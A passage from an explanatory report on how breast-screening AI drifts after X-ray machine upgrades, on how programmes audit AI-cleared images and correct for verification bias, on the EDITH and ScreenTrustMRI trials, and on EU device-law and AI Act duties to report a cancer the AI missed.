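| First human reader's recall rate | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Kelly and colleagues name three likely causes, of which newer X-ray machines are the most convincing. The old mammograms already contained a hint of this, because the software would have recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 women X-rayed on a newer Hologic model but only 6.3% of the 77,840 X-rayed on its predecessor. The newer model supplied too few of the images to affect the overall rate much.

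The second cause is that human readers had become more selective, especially at service 2. This widens the gap between the software and the humans but does not explain why the software's rate went up. The third is that cancer was more common among the women screened after the reset than among those screened before it, which mainly makes the two periods harder to compare.

### Recall rate as a stand-in

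After about two weeks, the researchers had almost no outcomes, so they used the recall rate. They wanted the software's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's, and the number of arbitrations to be less than 2.5 times the usual number. They raised the thresholds to meet these limits.

Only service 1 met the recall target, and only just. Its first reader's recall rate happened to rise from 3.8% to 4.7%, which raised the software's ceiling from 5.8% to 6.7%. Service 2 was still more than three percentage points over. Because the target depends on the human readers' recall rate, if they gradually recall fewer women, the software's threshold will be raised to match and both will miss more cancers.

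The recall rate is quick to measure because the software flags many women. At the original thresholds, it flagged about 440 of the 3,678 women, while screening would normally find about 30 cancers in a group that size. More than nine in ten flags were therefore on women with no detected cancer. A threshold chosen from the recall rate depends almost entirely on the scores of healthy women, and the researchers have to assume that the cancers still score above it.

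In London the assumption looks reasonable. Kelly and colleagues report an area under the curve of 0.98 for both the old and the new mammograms, meaning that a breast with cancer would score higher than one without it 98% of the time. The software still ranked breasts as well as before, and only the cut-off was wrong. However, the figure for the new mammograms rests on 73 cancers, all found by human readers, so it does not reflect cancers that both the readers and the software missed.

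Kelly and colleagues expect that resetting the threshold can correct moderate drift but that bigger changes in the images may require retraining the software. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a study of the Swiss screening programme donna, shows the limits of adjusting thresholds. Setting a separate threshold for each of three devices cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third, but the software alone still did worse than the programme's two readers and consensus meeting.

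### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

A Scottish team had already encountered the same problem. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, tested the commercial product Mia on 55,916 screens taken by the Aberdeen service between 2016 and 2019. At the supplier's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled. Mia's training data included Hologic images, but nobody had evaluated it on the Hologic model that Aberdeen used.

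The researchers gave the supplier 16,204 of the screens to work out a local threshold, which rose from 0.1117 to 0.2938 on a scale of 0 to 1. They then plotted Mia's monthly recall rate for each of the five X-ray machines. On four of them it jumped, on different dates. The cause was an upgrade of the manufacturer's software on those machines from version 1.7 to 1.8, which the researchers found in the technical data stored with each image. The monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% after it, although the AI itself had not changed.

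The human readers' results would not have revealed the problem, because the first reader's recall rate stayed in roughly the same range and sensitivity went from 85.4% to 87.9%. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* describes a similar jump after an upgrade that sharpened the images in a way people could hardly see.

The supplier eventually set two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from the old machine software and 0.4319 for images from the new. With these, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women. It would have caught 277 of the 303 cancers that screening found, compared with 261 for the first reader, and 47 of 138 interval cancers (34%), including all three that reviewers called clearly visible. The 34% looks better than the 25% for Google's software, but Mia would have flagged twice as many women.

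Setting a threshold for every combination of machine and software would be a big job nationally. The audit found seven models of X-ray machine in the UK, each with two to seven software versions, making 36 combinations. This count excludes image settings, which some centres customise. The seven Fujifilm machines had seven different versions, so each would need its own threshold. At Aberdeen's rate of about 3,700 women a year per machine, it would take nearly three years to collect the 10,000 cases that Google used per centre, and the software might well have changed again by then.

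When the Aberdeen team ran a newer version of Mia live in 2023, they paused all changes to the X-ray machines during the study. The supplier advised recalibrating first, but *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that a lack of time and governance rules prevented this, so the team used thresholds based on the old data. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, up from 13.0%. Ordinary variation or a machine update before the study began could explain the rise. The pause was feasible only because the study was short, since a screening programme can't freeze its equipment for years.

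### If the scores had dropped instead

Suppose a service screens 20,000 women a year with AI as the second reader, and an upgrade lowers the AI's scores. The share of women it flags falls from 6.5% to 3%, or from about 110 women a month to 50. Staff have fewer disagreements to arbitrate, and the service recalls fewer healthy women. The staff would be relieved, since using AI as the second reader increased arbitration readings by 60% in Kelly and colleagues' simulation. The manager would probably report that the software was now working normally.

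Meanwhile, the service is missing cancers. In the same simulation, a human and the AI together found 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and two humans found about 8.6. If the lower scores remove half of that gain, the service finds 188 cancers a year instead of 204, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The women whose cancers were missed would start falling ill over the next three years.

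Something like this happened in Aberdeen on paper. The first local threshold, 0.2938, came from a mixture of images from before and after the upgrade. It was much too low for the new images, so recalls jumped. It was also slightly too high for the old ones, so Mia would have flagged somewhat fewer women than intended, which would have drawn no complaints. If the supplier had based a single threshold on the new images alone, the fifth machine, which still had the old software, would have had a low recall rate that looked reassuring.

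Two other explanations for a drop in recalls are harmless, and a service can tell them apart by looking beyond the recall rate.

| | AI got better at dismissing harmless findings | Machine change lowered all scores | Fewer women with suspicious images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| First human reader's recall rate | Steady | Steady | Falls too |
| AI scores of cancers that the first reader found | Still high | Lower | Still high |
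| When it happens | With a new AI version | When a machine changes, one machine at a time | Gradually, or as clinics move between areas |

The third row is the most useful. On the old mammograms Kelly and colleagues used, the software flagged 91% of the cancers that screening had found. In three months, the first reader at this service would find about 38 cancers, and the AI would normally miss three or four of them. If a shift lowered its sensitivity for these cancers to 75%, it would miss nine or ten. Without a shift, it would seldom miss more than seven by chance, so the service could detect the problem within three months, and several services with the same machines could detect it sooner by pooling their figures. This works only if the first reader cannot see the AI's score, which rules it out for workflows like the Swedish trial's.

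In London the software produced its result a median of 18 minutes after the screen, whereas the first human reading took two days. So a service could compare each machine's scores with the previous month's every morning, without knowing who has cancer. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes formal statistical tests for changes in the incoming data and for a decline in performance. It lists the scarcity of confirmed outcomes as an unsolved problem, and that scarcity is worse in screening than in most of medicine.

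Rerunning the AI on a stored set of old mammograms is a good test of a new AI version, but it would not show the effect of a machine upgrade, because the old images would not change. Someone would have to image a standard object on the machine before and after each upgrade. The Aberdeen team suggests realistic breast phantoms, which are artificial breasts made for testing. Researchers can also simulate how the same image would look from a different scanner. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026), such simulations predicted whether real scanner changes would help or harm performance in 96% of cases, but underestimated the size of the effect. That study measured the area under the curve, which in London stayed at 0.98 while the recall rate was far too high. A stress test for screening should also report how many women the software would flag at the threshold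 in use.

A simpler check is to count how many images reach the AI. In the 2023 Aberdeen study, an old coding error caused a timeout after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the mammograms of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached the AI.

### Noisy weeks and small groups

Kelly and colleagues found that recall rates varied widely from week to week, which makes drift hard to spot. Some of this variation is chance. After the reset, service 1 screened about 465 women a week, so a recall rate of 6.7% means about 31 flags a week. Even if nothing had changed, most weeks would have between 20 and 42 flags, or 4% to 9% of the women screened. The two services together had only about eight cancers a week.

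The gap between the software's recall rate and the human's also depends on how many women are attending for the first time. On the old mammograms, the first human reader recalled 11.8% of first-timers, because there was no earlier image to compare, while the software recalled 7.1%. For returning women, the overall figures imply about 4.5% for the human and 6.4% for the software. If 5% of one week's women are first-timers, the software's recall rate is 1.6 percentage points higher than the human's. If 30% are, it is slightly lower. A manager who watched only this gap could easily mistake a week with many first-timers for drift. Comparing the software with the human separately for first-timers and returning women would avoid this.

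Checking that the software works equally well for different groups of women takes far more data. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers found by screening in each group. The London deployment had 73 across all groups. Even the large study of old mammograms had only 21 cancers among its 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity.

They estimate that each group needs 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, which seems too low. At their own detection rate of 8 per 1,000, each group would need 19,000 to 25,000, and their estimate fits only if cancers that appear later also count. A single service screening 20,000 women a year would need about a century to examine enough women from a group that makes up 1% of those screened. England could do it in about a year if services recorded ethnicity properly, but Kelly and colleagues say they often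 do not. Even if the software passed the check, it might still miss more interval cancers in one group than in another.

### How EDITH will count missed cancers

A trial now under way should give the UK its first randomised evidence on AI and interval cancers. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported the launch of the £10 million study, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), on 23 November 2026. The study is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gave 1 May as the planned date for the first women to join, so the trial is starting about six months late.

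Each of about 30 screening centres will use one AI product, assigned at random. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave the number of products as five. Within each centre, the trial randomises whole clinic days to one of three ways of reading:

- two human readers, as now
- one human reader, with the AI in place of the second
- triage by the AI, with one human reader for low-risk images and two for high-risk ones, and arbitration for every image with a very high score

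The main outcomes will be the detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers will look for at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women and no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Interval cancers over three years and cancers found at the next screen are secondary outcomes, and the main analysis will happen before the researchers can count either. If the detection rate goes up, the NHS could come under pressure to adopt AI nationally while the question of missed cancers is still open.

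The trial is large enough to eventually provide some evidence on interval cancers. Its 660,000 women would be split into three groups of about 220,000, each four times as large as the groups in the Swedish trial. The table uses England's current rates of 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, with 7% of those being false negatives.

| Compared with two human readers | Expected in each group | Difference that would stand out from chance |
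|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, all products | 660 | About 11% |
| False negatives, all products | 46 | About 40% |
| Interval cancers, one product | 132 | About 24% |
| False negatives, one product | 9 | About 90% |

Randomising by clinic day makes these figures slightly optimistic. If AI doubled the false negatives, interval cancers would rise by 46, or 7%, and the trial would probably not detect that from the rate alone. The increase would be obvious from a review of the women's earlier mammograms, with about 92 false negatives in one group and 46 in the other. The image review is therefore important, and the reviewers should not know which group each woman was in. They would also need to use the lowest category, false negative, more freely than reviewers at Cambridge, one of the trial's centres, who put one cancer in it among 55,010 women. At that rate there would be four false negatives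 in each group, too few to compare.

The results for single products will still be weak. A product that was 20% worse than two human readers could easily go unnoticed among the other four.

Recruitment is due to end in November 2028, so the last women will complete three years in November 2031. The quick cancer dataset would cover them by spring 2032 and the full registry data in 2033. By then the products and many of the X-ray machines will have changed.

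EDITH takes drift seriously. Each centre will start with a short set-up phase in which two people read the mammograms as usual and the AI reads them too, according to the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026). A threshold as wrong as London's would show up at once. One that was too high would be harder to detect, because a centre that screens 20,000 women a year finds only about 15 cancers a month to check the AI against.

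Women who have registered for the NHS's national data opt-out may still have their mammograms read with AI, but the trial will not collect their data. If the software misses a cancer in one of these women, only the ordinary interval cancer process can identify it.

The researchers also plan to develop a method of surveillance for a national rollout, and to run the competing products on the trial's mammograms to find out which works best with each make of X-ray machine. They are due to compare the products towards the end of the trial, when the data on interval cancers will still be incomplete. The comparison will therefore rank the products mostly on cancers that screening found, and someone will have to repeat it in the 2030s to learn which product missed the fewest interval cancers.

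## Re-checking a sample of negative results: eye screening in India and MRI in Sweden

The English trial of AI in breast screening will not have full figures on interval cancers until the 2030s. A programme can learn about some missed disease much sooner by re-examining a sample of the people whom the AI has just cleared. Specialists can re-read the same images, or the programme can offer a more sensitive test, such as magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Re-reading is cheap, but it finds only what a person can see in the image. Researchers in India have used re-reading to check software that reads eye photographs, and a hospital in Stockholm has tried MRI on women with normal mammograms.

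### An eye reader in Tamil Nadu

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until it threatens sight. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retina and grade the damage as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new vessels grow. Diabetes can also cause macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

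In 2018 Aravind Eye Hospitals, in southern India, began working with Google and its affiliate Verily on an AI reader called ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment). ARDA has since screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. It refers a patient to an ophthalmologist if it detects moderate or worse retinopathy or macular oedema in either eye, or if the photographs are too poor to grade.

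Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked how well the software was working. About once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023, they drew a random sample of roughly 400 images from all those the software had read for its users. The samples included 4,537 images from 45 Aravind sites, one per patient. Three graders from a pool of 20 American ophthalmologists assessed each image, and the researchers kept only those on which all three reached a consensus.

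| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | All sight-threatening disease, including macular oedema |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the sample | 146 | 398 |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| Share of people without the condition whom the software correctly passed | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Cases the software would not have referred | None | 3.7%, or about 15 |

The software graded four of the severe cases as moderate. This lowers its sensitivity but would not have harmed the patients, because a moderate grade is enough for a referral. The 15 or so cases it would not have referred were all macular oedema.

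Fifteen in 4,537 is about 3 per 1,000, which would be about 2,000 of the 600,000 people screened. Fewer people than that were probably left without care. The researchers checked only one image per patient, and the software may have referred some of these people because of another image. Ophthalmologists also examined every patient at the larger hospitals and remotely reviewed every case at the smaller "vision centres". Only patients at the diabetes clinics depended on the software alone, so misses matter most there.

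The software missed none of the 146 severe cases in the sample, which is good news, but 146 is a fairly small number. If the software failed to refer 2% of severe cases, a sample of that size would still show no misses about one time in 20. Brant and colleagues estimate that the software has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease since 2019. At a 2% miss rate, it would have missed more than 400 others. Half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years.

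Leaving out the images on which the graders could not agree probably makes the software look more accurate than it is, since images that divide three specialists are also likely to be hard for the software. The graders also saw only the photographs, which covered a 45-degree field, so they and the software could both miss disease near the edge of the retina. Macular oedema is hard to judge from a photograph, and the graders had to rely on fatty deposits near the centre of the retina as a sign of it.

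Even so, this is a much better check than most AI products get after they go on sale. Brant and colleagues believe it was the first large post-sale check of any approved eye-reading AI. They recommend that other companies publish similar figures despite the expense, which here included more than 13,000 gradings. Some of the team work for Google or Verily, so an independent programme would do better to draw the sample itself.

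Sampling every quarter can also reveal a fault in the software before a patient loses their sight. At the rates in the study, a quarterly sample of 400 images would contain about 13 severe cases. If a faulty update caused the software to classify one in five severe cases as normal, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those missed cases.

A simple random sample works for eye screening in India because about one gradable photograph in ten shows sight-threatening disease. Visible misses in breast screening are far rarer. The official English figure is one false negative in roughly 4,800 women, so a random sample as large as the Indian one would contain about one.

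### How Scotland checks its automated grading

Scotland's eye programme has used automated grading for much longer, with an older kind of software. It checks whether each photograph is good enough to use and looks for microaneurysms and dot haemorrhages, the tiny bulges and spots of bleeding that are early signs of retinopathy. Staff need to grade the photographs only if they are inadequate or the software finds signs of disease.

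Earlier research had suggested that the software could cut manual grading by more than 45%, but according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology, the Scottish programme first wanted evidence that it worked at other screening centres. Fleming, Goatman and colleagues (2013), in *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, ran it on 78,601 images from 33,535 consecutive patients at two regional programmes. Staff had already graded all the images by hand, and clinical experts arbitrated, so the researchers could see what the software would have filed without a person reading it, as the MAVARIC trial did for smears. The software performed as well as it had in the earlier study.

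That check was possible only because people had read everything, which they stopped doing once the software was in use. The World Health Organization's *Scotland, United Kingdom* reports that staff instead check the software's results continuously within the programme, and that an external quality exercise takes place twice a year to make sure everyone works to the same level. Such an exercise is a good way to compare graders with one another and with the software. To estimate how much disease the software is missing, though, it would have to use images chosen at random from patients the software had recently cleared.

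### Why checking only the positives misleads

The Indian researchers sampled from all the patients, whatever result the software had given them. Evidence on medical tests is often much less balanced, because doctors send people with positive results for a definitive test but seldom send those with negative results. If researchers include only the people who had the definitive test, they leave out most of the missed cases and overestimate the test's sensitivity. Statisticians call this verification bias. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, reanalysed one extreme case, a study of a breast examination that shines light through the tissue. Only 88 of its 900 patients had a biopsy.

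Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsy found cancer | 50 | 5 |
| Chance of having a biopsy | 75% | 10% |
| Weight for each person checked (1 ÷ chance) | 1.33 | 10 |
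| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 67 | 50 |

Judged by the biopsies alone, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors took biopsies from only one in ten of the people with normal scans, so each cancer they found there stands for about ten. The correction is to multiply each checked case by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated sensitivity = (50 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (50 ÷ 0.75 + 5 ÷ 0.10) = 67 ÷ 117 = 57%

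This method is called inverse probability weighting. It assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were as likely to have cancer as those who did not. If doctors chose the 40 people with normal scans because they had lumps, multiplying by ten would greatly overstate the number of missed cancers. A screening programme can make sure the assumption holds by choosing people at random within each group, recording each person's chance of selection, and getting a verdict on everyone chosen. The Indian study sampled at random, but it lost some of the hardest images afterwards because the graders disagreed.

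The correction is also unreliable when the check finds very few misses, as is normal in screening. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the estimated sensitivity would have been 77% if the biopsies had found two cancers among people with normal scans, and 87% if they had found one. They also describe a real study of HPV tests on samples that women took themselves, in which 122 of 435 women had a colposcopy. The study found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have lowered that to 70%.

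### Choosing which mammograms to read again

Suppose an AI reader has cleared 60,000 mammograms, 30 of which show a cancer that a careful radiologist could see. Twenty of the 30 are among the 6,000 mammograms with the highest scores, just below the threshold, and the other ten are scattered among the remaining 54,000. The screening service doesn't know how many cancers were missed or which mammograms show them, and it has the capacity to read 3,000 mammograms again.

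| How the service chooses | From the top 6,000 | From the other 54,000 | Cancers found, on average | Chance of finding any of the ten low-scoring cancers | Typical error in the estimated total of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 300 | 2,700 | 1.5 | 40% | 24 |
| Mostly high scores | 2,700 | 300 | 9 | 5% | 43 |
| A compromise | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3.7 | 31% | 19 |

Re-checking a random sample is inefficient. It finds one or two cancers, and about one time in five it finds none, which a manager could easily mistake for proof that the AI was missing nothing.

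Reading mostly high-scoring mammograms finds six times as many cancers for the same effort, and nine women get treatment earlier. But it is the worst of the three ways to estimate how many cancers the AI missed, because each cancer found in the top group counts as 2.2 in the estimate and each one found in the rest counts as 180. Usually the 300 low-scoring mammograms include no cancer, and the service estimates a total of about 20, which is a third too low. About one time in 20 they include one, and the estimate jumps to about 200. The estimates would average out to the right answer over many repetitions, but a service that does this once will get a number that is too low or far too high.

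Finding no cancers in a sample of 300 low-scoring mammograms also rules out very little. If one in 100 low-scoring mammograms showed a visible cancer, or 540 in all, a sample of 300 would still include none of those 540 about 5% of the time. The service would have to re-read about 14,000 low-scoring mammograms to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten visible cancers that are really there.

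Low-scoring scans matter because software that consistently fails to recognise a certain kind of tumour will give it a low score, not one just below the threshold. Low scores are common among cancers that are found later. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, more than half of 195 Norwegian interval cancers had scores below the top tenth, although many of those were presumably not visible at the time of screening.

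The choice therefore depends on what the service wants. Re-reading the negative results with the highest scores is worth doing as extra screening. Only a separate random sample of the low scores tests for a blind spot, and it should be as large as the service can manage. The compromise in the table gives the best estimate of the total, although a typical error of 19 on a total of 30 is still very large. Pooling results from several services that use the same version of the tool would help all three approaches.

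Re-reading would also lead to recalls of women who don't have cancer. If the radiologists recalled 4% of the 3,000, as they do in ordinary English screening, the service would call back about 120 women. Nine of them would have cancer if the sample were mostly women with high scores, and one or two if it were random. In ordinary screening, about 27 of every 120 women recalled have cancer.

The service should mix these images into routine work so that the radiologists don't know which ones the AI has cleared. A separate batch of 3,000 images that everyone expects to be normal would encourage the same haste as the "normal" label did in Germany.

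### MRI after a normal mammogram

Radiologists can't find a tumour that the mammogram does not show, however well a service chooses which mammograms to re-check. MRI with an injected contrast dye finds many of these tumours, but it costs too much to offer to everyone. The ScreenTrustMRI trial, at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, tested whether AI could pick out the women most likely to benefit from it.

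Each woman had received a normal result after two radiologists read her mammogram, so the trial checked the radiologists' work, and the AI only chose which women to check. The researchers had developed the AI tool, AISmartDensity, themselves. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, explain that it combines scores for the woman's risk of developing breast cancer in the next five years, how well her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and how suspicious the image looks. The tool is still a research product without regulatory approval, and the researchers trained it only on images from Hologic machines.

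Recruitment ran from April 2021 to April 2023. The tool scored 59,810 women with normal mammograms and rated 4,555 of them (7.6%) as high-risk, according to *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026), a Swedish report of the final results. The 2024 interim paper gave slightly lower figures, 4,103 of 59,354. The hospital invited 3,821 women, of whom 1,315 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 663 of them to be offered MRI and the rest to ordinary screening alone.

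The scan led to a cancer diagnosis in 36 of the 559 women who had it, or 64 per 1,000. Two radiologists had just cleared all of these women. An earlier Dutch trial called DENSE, which offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, found 16.5 per 1,000. Most of the 36 cancers were invasive, with a median size of 13 mm. Salim and colleagues note that some of the mammograms showed subtle signs in hindsight, and they plan to have radiologists reread them to find out how many of the women a reader could reasonably have recalled.

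Some of the extra cancers could be overdiagnosis, so the main outcome was early detection failure, which covers interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes (Hall 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*). Over 27 months, the rate was 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. In a trial of this size, that means about 17 women without MRI and about three with it, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance.

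The definition may favour MRI somewhat. Three of the 36 cancers that MRI found had already spread to the lymph nodes, and about a quarter measured 17 mm or more. The total of about three failures can't include all of these, so the researchers seem to have counted only cancers diagnosed after the scan. That is defensible, because without the scan doctors would have found the same tumours later, when they were probably larger. But the fivefold reduction then overstates how much the women benefited.

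The fall in interval cancers is less open to this objection. There were 19.4 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with MRI, compared with 4.1 fewer in the Dutch trial. Sweden's usual rate is about 2 per 1,000, so women with high scores had roughly ten times the usual risk of an interval cancer after a normal result. Researchers will need longer follow-up to learn whether fewer women die.

### The cancers with low scores

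ScreenTrustMRI is excellent evidence that a high AI score after a normal mammogram deserves attention. It could not find the cancers that the AI scored low, because no one with a lower score was eligible for the scan. Even if the AI missed every tumour of some type, MRI would have found the same 36 cancers and the trial would have looked just as successful.

The researchers followed the women with lower scores and found just under 3 early detection failures per 1,000. That rate is low, but it applies to a much larger group.

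| | High AI score | Lower AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4,555 | 55,255 |
| Early detection failures per 1,000, without MRI | 26 | Just under 3 |
| Women affected, if the rates hold for the whole group | About 120 | About 160 |

More than half of the women whose cancers were found late would have had a low score. If every woman with a high score were offered MRI and accepted, that would prevent a little under 100 of the 280 failures. These figures are rough because only about a third of the invited women joined the trial. Those who joined may have had a higher risk than those who did not, in which case an even larger share of the failures were among women with low scores.

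The researchers know about the cancers in women with low AI scores only because the disease eventually became apparent, so it is unclear how many of the tumours were present at the time of the mammogram.

A programme could close the gap by offering MRI to a random sample of women with low scores. Among high scorers, MRI found about two and a half cancers for every early detection failure in the women not scanned. If the same ratio held for low scorers, 1,000 scans would find about seven cancers. The scans would take about 200 hours of machine time at the trial's 12 minutes each. Radiologists could then review the seven mammograms and decide whether the AI reader should have flagged any.

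Seven cancers would be too few to measure the AI's sensitivity, though several similar tumours might suggest a type that it tends to miss. The harder question is whether the scans would be fair to the other 993 women. In the trial, radiologists thought 17% of the scans needed further investigation and took a biopsy from 13% of the women, and about half of the biopsies found no cancer. Among women with low AI scores, nearly all of the biopsies would find none. Some women would accept that risk in exchange for a more sensitive test, but the invitation would have to make clear that one purpose was to check the software.

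It may be easier to use scans that women would have for another reason. The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends MRI every two to three years for women aged 50 to 70 with extremely dense breasts. At Karolinska, only 682 of the 5,515 women with extremely dense breasts had a high AI score, so scanning all of them would check more than 4,800 women whom the AI had scored low. Salim and colleagues accept that choosing women by density could find some cancers that their tool would miss. These scans would not check women with the least dense breasts. Only 8 of those 6,927 women had a high score, so almost none would have an MRI whether women were chosen by density or by AI score. Mammograms are easiest to read in these women, so a radiologist taking a second look would have a good chance of seeing a cancer that the software missed.

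## Who must report a missed cancer: device law in the EU, the UK and the US

When a screening programme finds that its AI reader missed a visible cancer, the miss matters to every other hospital using the same software. AI readers are legally medical devices, so device law determines who must report the miss, to whom and how quickly.

The woman from the first section had a normal result in January 2027 and a cancer diagnosis in March 2029. In this example, reviewers finish examining her old mammogram on Friday 1 June 2029. They agree that the cancer was obvious, and the saved AI score was well below the threshold. The screening service emails the manufacturer on Monday 11 June. The duty of candour covers what the service tells her, but the other duties depend on where she lives. In the US and most of Europe, she would have been due another mammogram by 2029, so the example assumes that she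 missed it there.

### Whether a miss is an "incident" in EU law

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, manufacturers must report serious incidents to national regulators. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. An AI reader never touches the patient, so any harm it does is indirect. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), a non-binding guide endorsed by national regulators, lists misdiagnosis and delayed diagnosis as examples of indirect harm. A delay of more than two years in treating an obvious cancer should normally count as a serious incident.

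It is less clear that an incident happened. The Regulation defines an incident mainly as a malfunction or a deterioration in a device's performance, and performance means the ability to achieve the manufacturer's stated purpose. No manufacturer promises to find every cancer, and if the instructions for use give a sensitivity of 90%, software that misses one cancer in ten is working as described. The manufacturer can argue that this woman's cancer was one of the expected misses. A missed cancer is not a side-effect either, since the guide limits side-effects to unwanted medical changes in the body caused by normal use of the device. On this reading, the manufacturer only has to log the complaint.

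A careful manufacturer would probably report the case anyway. A manufacturer that is unsure whether a case is reportable must still report it within the deadline, and can reclassify it later if its investigation finds no incident. But the argument against reporting is reasonable enough that two companies with identical misses could easily act differently.

Drift is a stronger case for reporting. If an X-ray upgrade like the one in Aberdeen lowered the AI's scores, the AI manufacturer could argue that its device had not changed. However, the guide's examples of deterioration include a sensor that loses accuracy because of dust or chemicals in the air, which is also an outside cause. The guide also counts poor instructions on calibration as a possible incident, so a manufacturer that never told hospitals to recheck the threshold after an upgrade would have a weak argument against reporting.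 If a hospital had deliberately moved the threshold against the instructions, the guide would probably class this as "abnormal use", which the manufacturer must document but need not report as an incident.

The manufacturer has 15 days to report, starting the day after its first employee or representative hears of the case. An email to the person who trains the radiographers is enough. The limit drops to ten days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration. Any company selling cancer detection software will have anticipated missed cancers, so in practice ten days would apply only if the woman died. The limit is two days for a serious public health threat. A wrong threshold in dozens of hospitals might qualify, although according to the guide such a threat may become visible only once someone has noticed a pattern across many cases.

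The Regulation does not require the hospital to tell anyone. Governments must encourage doctors and patients to report, and national law can go further. Germany, for example, requires professional users to report suspected serious incidents. If a hospital reports to the regulator, the regulator must inform the manufacturer. If the manufacturer disagrees that the incident was serious, it can explain why in writing, and the regulator can overrule the manufacturer.

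### What the manufacturer has to look for

Manufacturers must also monitor their products without waiting for complaints. The Regulation requires them to run a surveillance system, set out in a written plan, that gathers performance data "actively and systematically" throughout a device's life. Software that informs a diagnosis falls into EU risk class IIa or higher. The manufacturer must update its safety report at least every two years for class IIa and every year for class IIb.

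The safety report has to cover the balance of benefit and risk, sales volume and the size of the population using the device. The Regulation does not specifically require a figure for sensitivity in use. For most software, the report goes to the notified body (the organisation that certified the product) and to regulators if they ask for it. Hospitals have no right to see it, although they decide whether to keep using the software.

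Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not serious in themselves. A manufacturer that regards each missed cancer as normal performance would count none of them. If misses rose enough to take the software below its stated sensitivity, that would clearly be a failure of performance. But the manufacturer would notice only if it knew the software's sensitivity in ordinary use, which requires knowing about the interval cancers.

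### The AI Act from August 2028

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties for "high-risk" AI, including AI in medical devices that need outside certification. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but an amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. The new date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* confirms that this group includes medical devices.

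In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of device law, *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), that would also have moved devices to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws. Most of the Act would then not have applied to devices directly, and its requirements would have reached them only through device law. The industry body MedTech Europe (2026) had lobbied for a single route of this kind, arguing against parallel obligations. Parliament and the Council rejected the move in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

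The revision of device law is a separate bill, which was still in progress in March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Legislators could return to the idea, but this seems unlikely because they have just rejected it. The Commission is more likely to reduce the overlap between the AI Act and device law. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection, and surveillance is an obvious candidate because both laws require it.

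The Act's most useful addition for missed cancers is a duty on the hospital. As passed in 2024, it requires organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor the system in line with its instructions, and to tell the supplier immediately if they identify a serious incident. The supplier must collect and analyse data on how the system performs. Device manufacturers do not have to report the same injury twice, because for devices the Act's incident reports cover only breaches of fundamental rights. Under these rules, the email of 11 June would have been compulsory and should have been sent ten days earlier.

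The duty applies only to incidents the hospital has identified, and the Act does not require hospitals to search a cancer registry for them. Hospitals must also keep the AI's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. For breast screening, that period ought to be several years, but a hospital that kept logs for only six months would have deleted its log of this woman's screen by the end of 2027.

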